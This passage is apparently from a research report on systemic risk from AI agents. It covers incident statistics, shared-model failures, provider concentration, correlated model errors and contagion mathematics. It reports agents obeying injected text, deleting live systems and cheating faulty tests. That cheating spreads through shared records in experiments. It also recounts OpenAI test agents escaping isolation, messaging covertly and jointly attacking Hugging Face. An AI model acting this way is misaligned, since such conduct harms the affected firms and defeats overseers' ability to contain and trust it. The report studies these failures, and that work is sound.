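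Selective disclosure makes the trend even harder to read. Firms usually choose whether to report an agent's mistake, and those that report more look worse. Of METR's 24 public cases, 21 come from documents that Anthropic published about its own models, and OpenAI supplied the other three. These counts do not show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. METR says it cannot rule out that companies missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

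New reporting rules can also change the number of recorded incidents. According to the OECD's monitor, after an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health website without permission, Australia's prime minister announced a regulator that will require rapid reporting of incidents. Reported incidents in Australia could then rise sharply even if agents there became safer.

Some reports also blame an agent for something a person did. On 14 October 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed a story from the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet about the reality series *The Challenge Sverige*. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the production company had given an AI agent access to its server and the agent had deleted the entire edited season. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about AI involvement. The story soon appeared in English under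 headlines such as Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

TV4 then investigated and found human error, with no AI involved. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that a backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to recut the series and the premiere moved to 2027. TV4 was investigating its own programme, so its finding is not independent, but a named executive and an investigation are better evidence than unnamed sources. Wang and colleagues count the case as one of the two in their catalogue that the sources contradicted.

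Mistaken attribution can also hide an agent's role in an incident. Some news reports blamed an outage at Amazon's cloud business on its coding agent Kiro, which had reportedly deleted and recreated a working environment. Amazon blamed badly configured access controls. Both accounts could be true, because an agent can delete an environment only if its access allows it. Whether the outage counts as an agent incident depends on which cause the record keeper considers more important.

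False reports like the Swedish one probably distort the totals only slightly, since Wang and colleagues found so few. Missing reports matter more, because a firm may never discover that an agent caused a loss, particularly if the agent reported that everything went well.

Kumar and colleagues therefore decline to estimate how common incidents are from their registry. They point out that NASA, which runs a voluntary reporting scheme for aviation, likewise warns that its reports cannot show the total number of events or a reliable trend. Aviation authorities can at least divide known accidents by the number of flights. The same calculation is impossible for agents because the total number of actions they take is unknown.

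The counts also give every event the same weight. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's test agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and Wang and colleagues count this as one incident. Total damage could therefore rise from one year to the next even if the number of incidents falls.

The number of real incidents without an attacker very probably rose in 2026. If it had stayed level, publicity would have had to grow more than fourfold to explain the rise in reported incidents outside vendors' evaluations, and publicity for AI incidents in general seems to have grown far more slowly. Whether agents became more or less likely to cause harm per action is unknown. It is also uncertain whether the number of real attacks rose or fell, because the 40% rise in reported attacks could easily come from researchers testing more products.

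### Which settings produce the most incidents

The 199 incidents in ROGUE-AI fall into ten settings. The table's third column counts cases where the agent obeyed instructions in outside text, as in prompt injection. The last column counts cases where the agent acted on the wrong file, account or amount, or took a major step that a human process would have checked first.

| Setting | Incidents | Obeyed outside text | Wrong target or unchecked step |
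|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 67 | 27 | 27 |
| Vendors' evaluations | 30 | 0 | 7 |
| Add-on tools and extensions | 28 | 9 | 1 |
| Workplace assistants | 17 | 15 | 1 |
| Web browsing | 17 | 12 | 3 |
| Personal assistants | 15 | 9 | 5 |
| Payments and trading | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Several agents together | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Customer service | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Cloud operations | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Coding agents account for 40% of incidents outside vendors' evaluations, far more than any other type of agent. Software engineering also made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. The two sources cover different companies and periods, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that coding agents cause more incidents per action than other agents.

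Of the 25 incidents in which an agent acted on the wrong target, 21 involved coding agents. In one, Claude Code ran a command that deleted DataTalks.Club's entire live system. Coding agents often use commands that can delete a great deal at once, and a test system can look almost the same as the live one.

Workplace assistants and browsing agents show the opposite pattern, and most of their incidents involve outside text. Many of these incidents are researchers' demonstrations, and current models resist such attacks fairly well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in its 138 test sessions with planted instructions or similar outside text, but it caused harm in 26% of its sessions without an attacker. Malicious tools are more dangerous than planted text. The five models caused harm in 49% to 73% of sessions when the rebuilt incident involved a tool or package that was malicious or had changed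 after approval.

Ten incidents in payments and trading are too few to show a trend. The settings also group agents by type of software, not by industry. If a bank's coding agent deleted customer records, the incident would appear under coding, so the low count for payments is weak evidence of how often agents cause trouble at banks.

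## Failures shared through common models and providers

A common shock is a single fault that affects many agents at once because they share a model, tool or provider. For example, a dental practice in Leeds and a freight company in Rotterdam might use agents from different software firms that both rely on the same AI model, running in the same cloud company's data centres. If the model stops responding, the practice cannot book patients and the freight company cannot clear its containers through customs.

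An outage is easy to notice because the agents stop. After a bad update, they keep working but handle some requests worse, perhaps for days. A security flaw may have no visible effect until an attacker uses it, and the same attack may then work on every customer. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add the case of a regulator forcing a model off the market. They point out that these faults, unlike a hurricane, have no outside trigger and no obvious scale of severity.

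The provider changes the model on its own computers, so a bad update can reach customers without their installing anything. Some providers let customers stay on a fixed version, which delays a bad update until the provider retires that version but does not protect against an outage.

Many firms do not know which models they depend on. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe a supply chain in which one company trains the model, others adapt it, and the firm that uses it sees only the finished product. No one in the chain has complete information. A second 2025 report by the investment firm Menlo Ventures found that more than half of corporate AI spending went to applications, where the buyer may never deal with the model's provider.

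Shared tools create the same problem. Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) reports on data from more than 3,000 corporate accounts at the security company Snyk. Firms' AI systems looked about three times larger when the count included the tools, packages and data sources around the models. Using a different model may not help if the tool is at fault. In the rebuilt incidents described earlier, each of the five models caused harm in about half or more of the sessions with a malicious or altered tool.

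### CrowdStrike and the cloud outages

The best-known shared fault of recent years came from security software, not AI agents. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a new configuration file to Falcon, its program that watches Windows computers for attacks. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the file relied on a 21st input value, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. A bug in CrowdStrike's automatic check let the mismatch through. Because Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer.

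Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines still cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments, because the customers included many large organisations that other people rely on. Parametrix, which models outages for insurers, estimated the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

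Some customers had set Falcon to stay on an older version. This did not protect them, because the setting did not cover configuration files, which CrowdStrike sent to everyone at once. A firm that stays on an older AI model could have the same problem if the provider changes a safety filter or a tool around the model.

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but repairs took days because staff had to fix many machines by hand. A model provider could probably restore an earlier version for all its customers much faster, but this would not reverse payments that agents had sent or recover records they had deleted in the meantime. Those actions would cause more lasting damage than the downtime.

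The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) cites recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft as examples of how trouble at one provider can affect many firms at once. It also warns that cheap, openly available AI models could help attackers find flaws that firms and their suppliers share. From March 2027, UK authorities will collect more consistent data on firms' important suppliers, which suggests that they cannot yet see all of these dependencies.

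Outages that happen close together do not necessarily have a common cause, because chance produces clusters more often than people expect. If large outages occurred independently at an average of one a week (an invented rate), five or more would fall in the same calendar week about once every five years. A week like that is therefore weak evidence of a common cause.

### How concentrated the providers are

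Estimates of provider shares disagree about which company leads, partly because they measure different things:

| Source | What it measures | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | Production use | 25% | 32% | 20% |
| Briefly, on Menlo's later figures for 2025 | US spending on production use | 27% | 40% | – |
| a16z, late 2025 | Spending on models | 56% | – | – |
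| a16z, late 2025 | Firms using the provider in production | – | 44% | – |
| Yipit panel, in a16z | Firms using the provider | About 85% | Near 55% | – |

The first row comes from a Menlo Ventures (2025) survey of production use, meaning use in working systems rather than tests. The later Menlo figures cover spending on models that firms' own software calls directly, according to Briefly's *While Google and OpenAI battle for model dominance, Anthropic is quietly winning*. For *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, the investment firm a16z surveyed 100 technology chiefs at some of the world's 2,000 largest companies, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. The shares of firms add up to more than 100% because a firm can use several providers.

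Menlo has invested in Anthropic and a16z in OpenAI, and each investor's survey ranks the company it backed first. This does not prove bias, since the two surveys also reached different firms, but neither figure for the leader is very reliable on its own. The figures are also about a year old, and market shares can change quickly: in Menlo's data, OpenAI's share of use halved between late 2023 and mid-2025. The OECD also finds that the market for these models has been dynamic, although it sees lasting risks in other parts of the AI supply chain.

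A change of leader does not necessarily make the market less concentrated. One standard measure of concentration, the Herfindahl index, is the sum of the squared market shares. Menlo's mid-2025 figures give an index of about 0.21, equivalent to between four and five providers of equal size. The technology chiefs in the a16z survey expected OpenAI to take 53% of spending in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18% each, which gives an index of about 0.35, equivalent to fewer than three equal providers.

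*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, unlike these surveys, counts agents, and it found that nearly all of its 30 products rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The count includes products from those three companies, which use their own models, and it does not weight products by number of users. According to the AI Agent Index website, 20 of the 30 products, including 12 of the 13 agents for businesses, support the Model Context Protocol for connecting to tools. A serious flaw in a widely used implementation of the protocol could therefore affect agents built on competing models. Leon Staufer, who led the index, warns in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that a price change, outage or safety regression in one model could affect hundreds of agents.

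Many firms already use more than one provider. In the Yipit panel, about 85% of firms use OpenAI and about 55% use Anthropic, so at least about 40% use both. But a firm can use two providers without having a backup for either. If it writes code with Claude and answers customers with GPT, each task still stops when its provider fails.

### Why the common part does not average out

Nagaraj and Lee prove that adding more agents cannot remove the risk of a common shock. In their Theorem 2.4, the loss of agent number k has two parts:

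loss of agent k = a_k × J + ξ_k

The common shock, J, is the same for every agent and equals M dollars with probability p and zero otherwise. Agent k's exposure to the shock is a_k, and these exposures average 1. The last term, ξ_k, is the agent's own loss. It averages μ and is independent of the shock and of other agents' own losses.

The theorem concerns the expected shortfall of the average loss per agent. If τ is the level, such as 0.99 for the worst 1% of years, then as the number of agents grows without limit:

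expected shortfall of the average loss → M × p / (1 − τ) + μ

The ordinary expected loss is only M × p + μ. The gap between the two is M × p × τ / (1 − τ), which is zero only if the shock can never happen.

Suppose a shared fault costs each firm $1 million and happens once in 200 years, so p is 0.5%. Each firm's own losses average $2,000 a year. The expected annual loss per firm is $5,000 + $2,000 = $7,000. Half of the worst 1% of years contain the fault and cost each firm about $1,002,000, and the other half cost about $2,000. Expected shortfall, the average loss across those worst years, is about $502,000, or about 70 times the expected loss.

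As in the earlier simulation, independent losses average out because firms' bad years rarely coincide. If each firm's own losses have a standard deviation of $50,000, the average across 100 firms has a standard deviation of $5,000, and the average across 10,000 firms has one of $500. The common shock does not average out, because if it costs each of 10,000 firms $1 million, the average loss is still $1 million.

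To complete the proof, Nagaraj and Lee need to show that expected shortfall converges along with the average loss. They use the fact that if two losses differ by some amount on average, their expected shortfalls differ by at most that amount divided by 1 − τ. At the 99% level, this limit is 100 times the average difference. Since the independent part converges to μ, the average difference approaches zero, and so does 100 times that difference.

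The result holds per agent, so the total loss grows with deployment. In the example, 100 firms have a combined expected shortfall of at least $50.2 million, and 10,000 firms have one of at least $5.02 billion. The loss to the whole economy rises a hundredfold even though each firm's share of the common loss is unchanged.

The formula holds only if the shock is no more frequent than the worst cases under study, which at the 99% level means at most once a century. If it is more frequent, all of the worst 1% of years contain it, and expected shortfall rises no further than M + μ. The theorem also assumes that p and M are known. Nagaraj and Lee note that their result is a version of a standard one for bank loans, with a recession in place of the shared model. Nobody has a record of AI model failures, comparable to banks' records of many recessions, from which to estimate p.

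### Whether more sectors spread the risk

An economy might be safer if hospitals, banks and farms all use agents than if only banks do, because a bad year for banks can be a good one for farms. The more strongly losses in different sectors move together, the smaller this benefit is.

Take a large number of firms, divided equally among S sectors, whose losses all have the same variance. Two firms in the same sector have a correlation of ρ_within, and two firms in different sectors have a lower correlation, ρ_across. Averaging over the many firms in one sector removes their independent losses but leaves a variance of ρ_within times one firm's variance. Averaging over the S sectors then gives:

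variance of the average loss = [ρ_across + (ρ_within − ρ_across) / S] × one firm's variance

The second term shrinks as sectors are added, but the first never does. The table shows the standard deviation of the average loss as a share of one firm's, with a within-sector correlation of 0.3:

| Number of sectors | Cross-sector correlation 0.05 | Cross-sector correlation 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
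| 2 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

With the low cross-sector correlation, spreading over ten sectors halves the standard deviation. With the high correlation, doing so reduces the standard deviation by less than a tenth, and going from ten sectors to fifty hardly reduces it further.

These correlations are made up, and no one has measured the real ones for agents, but common models fairly clearly raise them. A hospital and a bank that use different software have few reasons to fail on the same day, so the correlation between their failures should be low. If both depend on the same model, a bad update could make them fail together. Software written by agents can also connect sectors. In earlier figures, healthcare and energy firms built software with coding agents almost as often as technology firms did.

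Diversification across sectors therefore reduces risk from causes specific to one sector, such as a change in hospital billing rules that every hospital's agent mishandles, but it does little to reduce risk from a fault in a model that all the sectors use.

### Splitting agents between providers

Using several providers should help more, at least if their faults are independent. In the earlier example, each firm loses $1 million in a shared fault. Leaving aside the firms' own losses, if half of them moved to a second, equally reliable provider, both providers would fail in the same year only once in 40,000 years. With a single provider, a failure strikes every firm once in 200 years.

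Yet expected shortfall at the 99% level stays at $500,000 per firm, because a fault now affects half as many firms but happens twice as often, and nearly all such years still fall within the worst 1%. With four equal providers, some provider fails in about 2% of years, too many to fit in the worst 1%, and expected shortfall drops to about $254,000. A second provider is therefore more useful for preventing all firms from stopping at once than for reducing average losses in bad years.

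All of this assumes that different providers fail for different reasons. That is reasonable for many outages, since a broken data centre at one company need not affect another. The assumption is weaker for mistakes, because the providers' models may have learned the same things from similar data.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) made the modern argument about algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) summarises their finding that a shared algorithm can leave everyone worse off even if it is more accurate than the alternatives. In their hiring model, each firm has good reason to adopt the more accurate ranking of candidates. But if two firms use the same ranking, an error in it misleads both, and the second firm no longer provides an independent opinion. This loss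 can occur without an outage or attack.

Firms that choose different models can avoid this problem only if the models make different mistakes. Hacker and colleagues therefore treat several models failing together as a different kind of systemic risk from one widely used model failing.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random. Models from the same company picked the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

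In a hiring simulation with real résumés, each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms judged independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a model picked at random from a varied set, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably poor matches whom any sensible method would reject, so shared errors explain only part of the gap.

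Newer studies mostly agree that different models tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is expected because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3.

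*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent opinions. For n models with an average correlation of ρ, that number is n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ), so nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding models with the same average correlation cannot raise the number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6, for the same reason that adding sectors stops helping. Using models from different families lowers the correlation modestly. On questions about images, *Hidden Clones* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families.

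*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared ten models on 62 questions. One cluster of models had an average correlation of 0.90, but Claude and Gemini, the two most faithful models in the test, had a correlation of just 0.12. The forecasting study put the same two model families at 0.74. The number of questions was small, and the tasks and model versions differed, so a pair's correlation on one task is probably a poor guide to its correlation on another. A bank that wants a second model as a safeguard would have to test both on its own work.

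Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail together. For example, suppose three models each get half the questions wrong, with no correlation between the errors of any two. If their errors are fully independent, all three fail on one question in eight. But all three could instead fail on one question in four, with exactly one model failing on each remaining question and those failures split equally among them. Each model would still be wrong half the time, and every pair would still have zero correlation.

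Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an effect of this kind in practice. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. With so few shared failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Some of the 17 may also reflect errors in the answer key or the automatic marking, since a wrong key makes every model look wrong. The mathematical point holds regardless of the count, and it also applies to the sector formula, which uses only correlations between pairs of firms.

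The rebuilt incidents described earlier offer some direct evidence that different models make the same mistakes when they act, as well as when they answer test questions. Whether agents caused harm depended far more on the situation than on the model, which suggests that a situation that leads one model to cause harm will often lead others to do so too. There were exceptions, such as the model that never wiped the shared database. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) also finds that in financial markets, when agents share model behaviour, part of their combined actions does not average out.

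Using models from different providers therefore gives good protection against an outage at one provider and some protection against a bad update. It gives much less protection against the kinds of requests that most models get wrong.

### The case for a few strong providers

Breaking up a concentrated market could make failures more common. A large provider can afford spare data centres, engineers on duty at night and a security team that a small one cannot. It also hears about faults from many customers and can fix them for everyone.

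*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examines 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 in a Microsoft system that runs AI models for customers. Automatic monitoring detected about 74% of them. About 96% affected a single endpoint, the address through which customers' programs reach a particular model. So a large provider can have more than one serious incident a day and still keep nearly all of them from spreading through its system.

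Microsoft grades incidents from 0, the most severe, to 4, and all 156 in the study have a grade of 2 or 2.5. Either no incident of grade 0 or 1 happened in those three months, or the study left them out, so the data provide little evidence about the rare, very wide outages that matter most here. A single endpoint may also serve many firms. Without a matching study of small providers, the data cannot show that large providers fail less often.

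Even if they do, the benefit mostly shows up in ordinary years. Compare the single provider that fails once in 200 years with ten small ones that each serve a tenth of the firms and fail, independently, in 3% of years. A failure again costs each affected firm $1 million:

| Measure | One strong provider | Ten weaker providers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per firm per year | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| Average loss per firm in the worst 1% of years | $500,000 | About $229,000 |
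| Chance that at least half the firms are hit in a given year | 1 in 200 | About 1 in 185,000 |

The ten weaker providers cost firms six times as much on average, so most firms would reasonably prefer the strong one. But with the ten, the worst years are less than half as bad, and failures that hit half the economy almost disappear. Firms that each choose sensibly can therefore create a market that is worse for everyone who depends on them as a group. If the ten share a cloud company or make the same mistakes, they lose much of this advantage, and firms would have more frequent failures without much added protection.

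Deliberate attacks further weaken the case for concentration. Nagaraj and Lee point out that the reward for a successful attack can grow with the number of agents it reaches, while the work needed to prepare it stays the same. Attackers may therefore have more reason to target a provider as it gains customers, even if its accidents become no more frequent. The most popular provider may have the best defences and still face a rising chance of a very large failure.

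## Failures that spread from one agent to another

A failure spreads when one agent's error causes another agent to go wrong. Suppose a wholesaler's agent records a delivery of 400 crates as 4,000. A supermarket's agent reads the figure and cancels its orders with two other suppliers, whose own agents then send their drivers home. The other agents acted sensibly on false information. A common shock, such as a bad update to a model all four firms use, would affect each firm directly, even if they had never traded. Disconnecting the wholesaler's agent would protect the supermarket from the wrong figure but not from the bad update.

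### How one failure causes another

The simplest way for a failure to spread between agents is through shared passwords or shared data. If two agents log in with the same password, an attacker who takes over one can reach everything the other can. An agent that corrupts a customer database spoils the work of every agent that reads from it.

A faulty output can also become another agent's input. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of research agents trying to prove mathematical theorems. One agent found that it could redefine a theorem's symbols so that an unproven statement became trivially true, and the automatic checker accepted the result. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The group soon had "solutions" to all 34 remaining problems.

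A compromised agent can also cause harm by asking another agent to act. A compromised purchasing agent might tell the payments agent that an invoice is urgent and that the finance director has approved it. The payments agent then sends the money using its own legitimate permissions, so a security team checking the payments agent for a break-in would find nothing wrong.

### The branching ratio

The branching ratio is the average number of further agents or firms to which one failure spreads directly. If it is 0.5, one failure causes half a failure on average, which causes a quarter, and so on. The total, including the first, is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2. For any branching ratio β below 1:

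average number of failures = 1 / (1 − β)

If each failure causes an average of 0.8 further failures, a single initial failure leads to an average of 5 failures in total, including the first. At 0.9, the total is 10. Above 1, each round of failures is on average larger than the last, and growth can continue until few unaffected agents remain.

Nagaraj and Lee prove a version of this in their Theorem 2.7. They take a large network in which any two agents have the same small chance of being linked, and each agent has c links on average. A failure starts at one random agent and crosses each link with probability q, so the branching ratio is c × q. If it is below 1, the average number of affected agents stays limited however large the network grows. If it is above 1, the failure may still die out early, but it may also reach a fixed share S of all agents, where

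S = 1 − e^(−βS)

The equation for S, the share of agents that fail, follows from the chance that an agent escapes. With a branching ratio of β, an average of βS failures would reach any given agent through its links. In a large random network, the chance that none reaches it is e^(−βS), which must equal 1 − S, the share that escapes. If β is 2, S is about 80%. S is also the chance that a single starting failure spreads widely, so when β is 2, about one in five starting failures dies out early.

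### How adoption can cross the threshold

Wider use of agents raises the branching ratio because more of each firm's partners have an agent that can fail in turn. Take firms with an average of 20 trading partners each, of which a share a use agents. If a failure passes to each partner's agent with probability 0.1, then:

branching ratio = 20 × a × 0.1 = 2a

The ratio reaches 1 when half of all firms use agents. For an economy of 10,000 firms, the formulas give:

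| Share of firms using agents | Branching ratio | Typical reach of one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.25 firms on average |
| 30% | 0.6 | 2.5 firms on average |
| 45% | 0.9 | 10 firms on average |
| 55% | 1.1 | About 970 firms, if it takes off |
| 70% | 1.4 | About 3,600 firms, if it takes off |
| 100% | 2.0 | About 8,000 firms, if it takes off |

At 70% adoption, an outbreak that takes off reaches about half of all adopters. At 55% adoption, it reaches about 18% of them, and more than four in five initial failures die out before spreading that far.

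Higher adoption increases the damage even below the threshold. When more firms use agents, there are also more first failures (see the section on incident numbers). If each agent is equally likely to start a failure, raising adoption from 30% to 45% increases the number of first failures by half, and each then reaches four times as many firms. The total number of firms affected therefore rises sixfold.

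The inputs are invented, and the threshold depends heavily on them. If a failure passed to a partner's agent with probability 0.5, the threshold would fall to 10% adoption. With a probability of 0.05, the ratio would reach 1 only if every firm had an agent. Nobody has measured this probability for real firms, so the example can't be used to estimate how close any economy is to the threshold. It does show why years of small, contained failures are weak evidence of safety at higher adoption.

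### What real networks change

Hubs in business networks, such as payment processors and large software suppliers, can lower the threshold greatly. Suppose 99% of firms have 10 partners and 1% have 1,010. The average is still 20, but about half of all links lead to a hub. A failure that follows a random link therefore has about an even chance of reaching a hub, and from there it can spread to about 1,000 other firms. On average, a firm reached through a random link has 514 onward partners, so with the same 0.1 probability the ratio reaches 1 when just under 2% of firms use agents. Hubs may have better defences than small firms, which would raise the threshold, and a hub that uses no agents could not pass on a failure in this way.

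Clusters usually slow the spread of a failure. In a town where the builders, plumbers and merchants all trade with one another, many of a failed firm's links lead to firms that have already failed. But early adopters may trade mainly with other early adopters, as software companies do. Their part of the economy could then cross the threshold while adoption across the whole economy is still low.

Firms can also limit the spread once they notice a failure. If the supermarket learns that the wholesaler's figures are wrong, for example, it can stop its agent from reading them. Because the formulas assume that the chance of further spread stays constant, they will overestimate an outbreak that lasts for weeks, but may be about right for one that ends before anybody notices.

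### When technical links and persuasion add up

Agents that can send one another requests have two networks. One consists of technical links, such as shared passwords and tools. The other consists of who can put a message in front of whom. In their Theorem 2.21, Nagaraj and Lee show that under certain conditions the two branching ratios add:

combined ratio = c × q + c′ × p

Here c′ is the average number of agents that one agent can address, and p is the chance that an agent accepts a harmful request. If the technical ratio is 0.8 and the persuasion ratio is 0.4, each is below the threshold, but their sum, 1.2, is above it. An outbreak that takes off then reaches about 31% of all agents. A security team that checked only the technical links would wrongly conclude that the system was safe.

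Adding the two ratios assumes that a failed agent spreads the failure by both routes, however the failure reached it, which may not be true. An agent that another agent persuaded to make a bad payment has no stolen password or malicious code to pass on, so it may only be able to persuade others. In that case, the outbreak can grow without limit only if one of the two ratios exceeds 1 on its own. With ratios of 0.8 and 0.4, an outbreak that starts with a technical failure would reach about eight agents on average, however many agents there were in total.

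The right version depends on the work that agents share. Nagaraj and Lee think the additive version usually fits a shared workspace, because the harmful action there is often writing to files that other agents read. The case for it seems weaker for agents at separate firms that exchange only orders and invoices. Nagaraj and Lee recommend the sum as the cautious figure for supervisors, since it may overstate the true ratio but cannot understate it.

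Using different models may also protect less against persuasion than against attacks on code. An attack on one program's code often fails against another program, but a convincing story about an urgent invoice might work on any agent that pays invoices. Nagaraj and Lee raise this as a possibility but do not prove it in their model.

Spread between agents can also make a common shock larger. Suppose 2% of agents have a setting that exposes them to a shared fault, and they pass the setting on with a branching ratio of 0.8. The exposed share rises to about 8% before the fault strikes, according to the formula in Nagaraj and Lee's Corollary 2.22.

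### Cheating that spread in experiments

The best experimental evidence that agents copy misbehaviour comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents in total. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that tricked the test, which the instructions forbade.

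Vaid found that 7% of agents built on the model GPT-5.6-luna cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents in one team might behave alike for other reasons, so the stronger evidence comes from experiments in which Vaid controlled the contents of the record. With one accepted cheat in the record, the share of GPT-5.6-luna agents that cheated rose from 44% to 96%. GPT-4.1 went from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6-terra from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But in a study by Hu and colleagues, which Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

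Cheating can spread even when it is caught, because a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to do it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated as well.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Vaid instructed one agent in each network to cheat, and 64 others submitted honest work. Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats grew from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

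At first, only six agents in each network could see the planted cheat. They were about 3% of the agents whose behaviour Vaid was measuring, so much of the 11% must have started elsewhere. Vaid found one likely reason in a separate experiment, where agents also cheated more often after seeing six honest teammates fail the test. Cheating therefore seems to have started in many places in the networks, as well as spreading between neighbours.

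Warnings worked well if they came early. When honest agents in the networks posted messages about the faulty test, cheating was at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without the messages. In small teams, one warning cut the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2. But once the record showed a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

All of these tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the habit did not always last. The agents also worked in a shared system, where copying is easy. The results are good evidence that misbehaviour can spread within a team of agents, but they provide no estimate of how often a failure would pass from one company's agent to another's.

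### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI misbehaved together on a large scale, although no one had planned it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company was testing how well several models could attack software when the agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release.

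METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and between 8 and 13 July they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI put the number of separate actions in the intrusion at roughly 17,600, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*.

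The events took place over more than two months. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI. The date of the main attack comes from METR, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the June alert.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
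| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident, and the repairs happen to erase the messages |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–12 July | Main attack on Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

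This was an evaluation, and OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards that protect its commercial products. In a later test, adding the standard ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software made the model more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. The incident is therefore evidence of what capable agents can do together without those safeguards, but a poor guide to how often customers' agents would do such a thing.

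It is harder to say how much of the misbehaviour spread from one agent to another. OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from one another as one of four causes. In one case, an agent stopped because it thought the attack was unauthorised, then carried on after another agent told it to go ahead. Other agents read the messages and refused to take part. But the agents also had a problem in common, since 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Some of the 700 agents might therefore have misbehaved without any influence from the others.

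It is clearer that the messages made the agents more capable. METR found that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some agents gathered information for the rest at the risk of failing their own task. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

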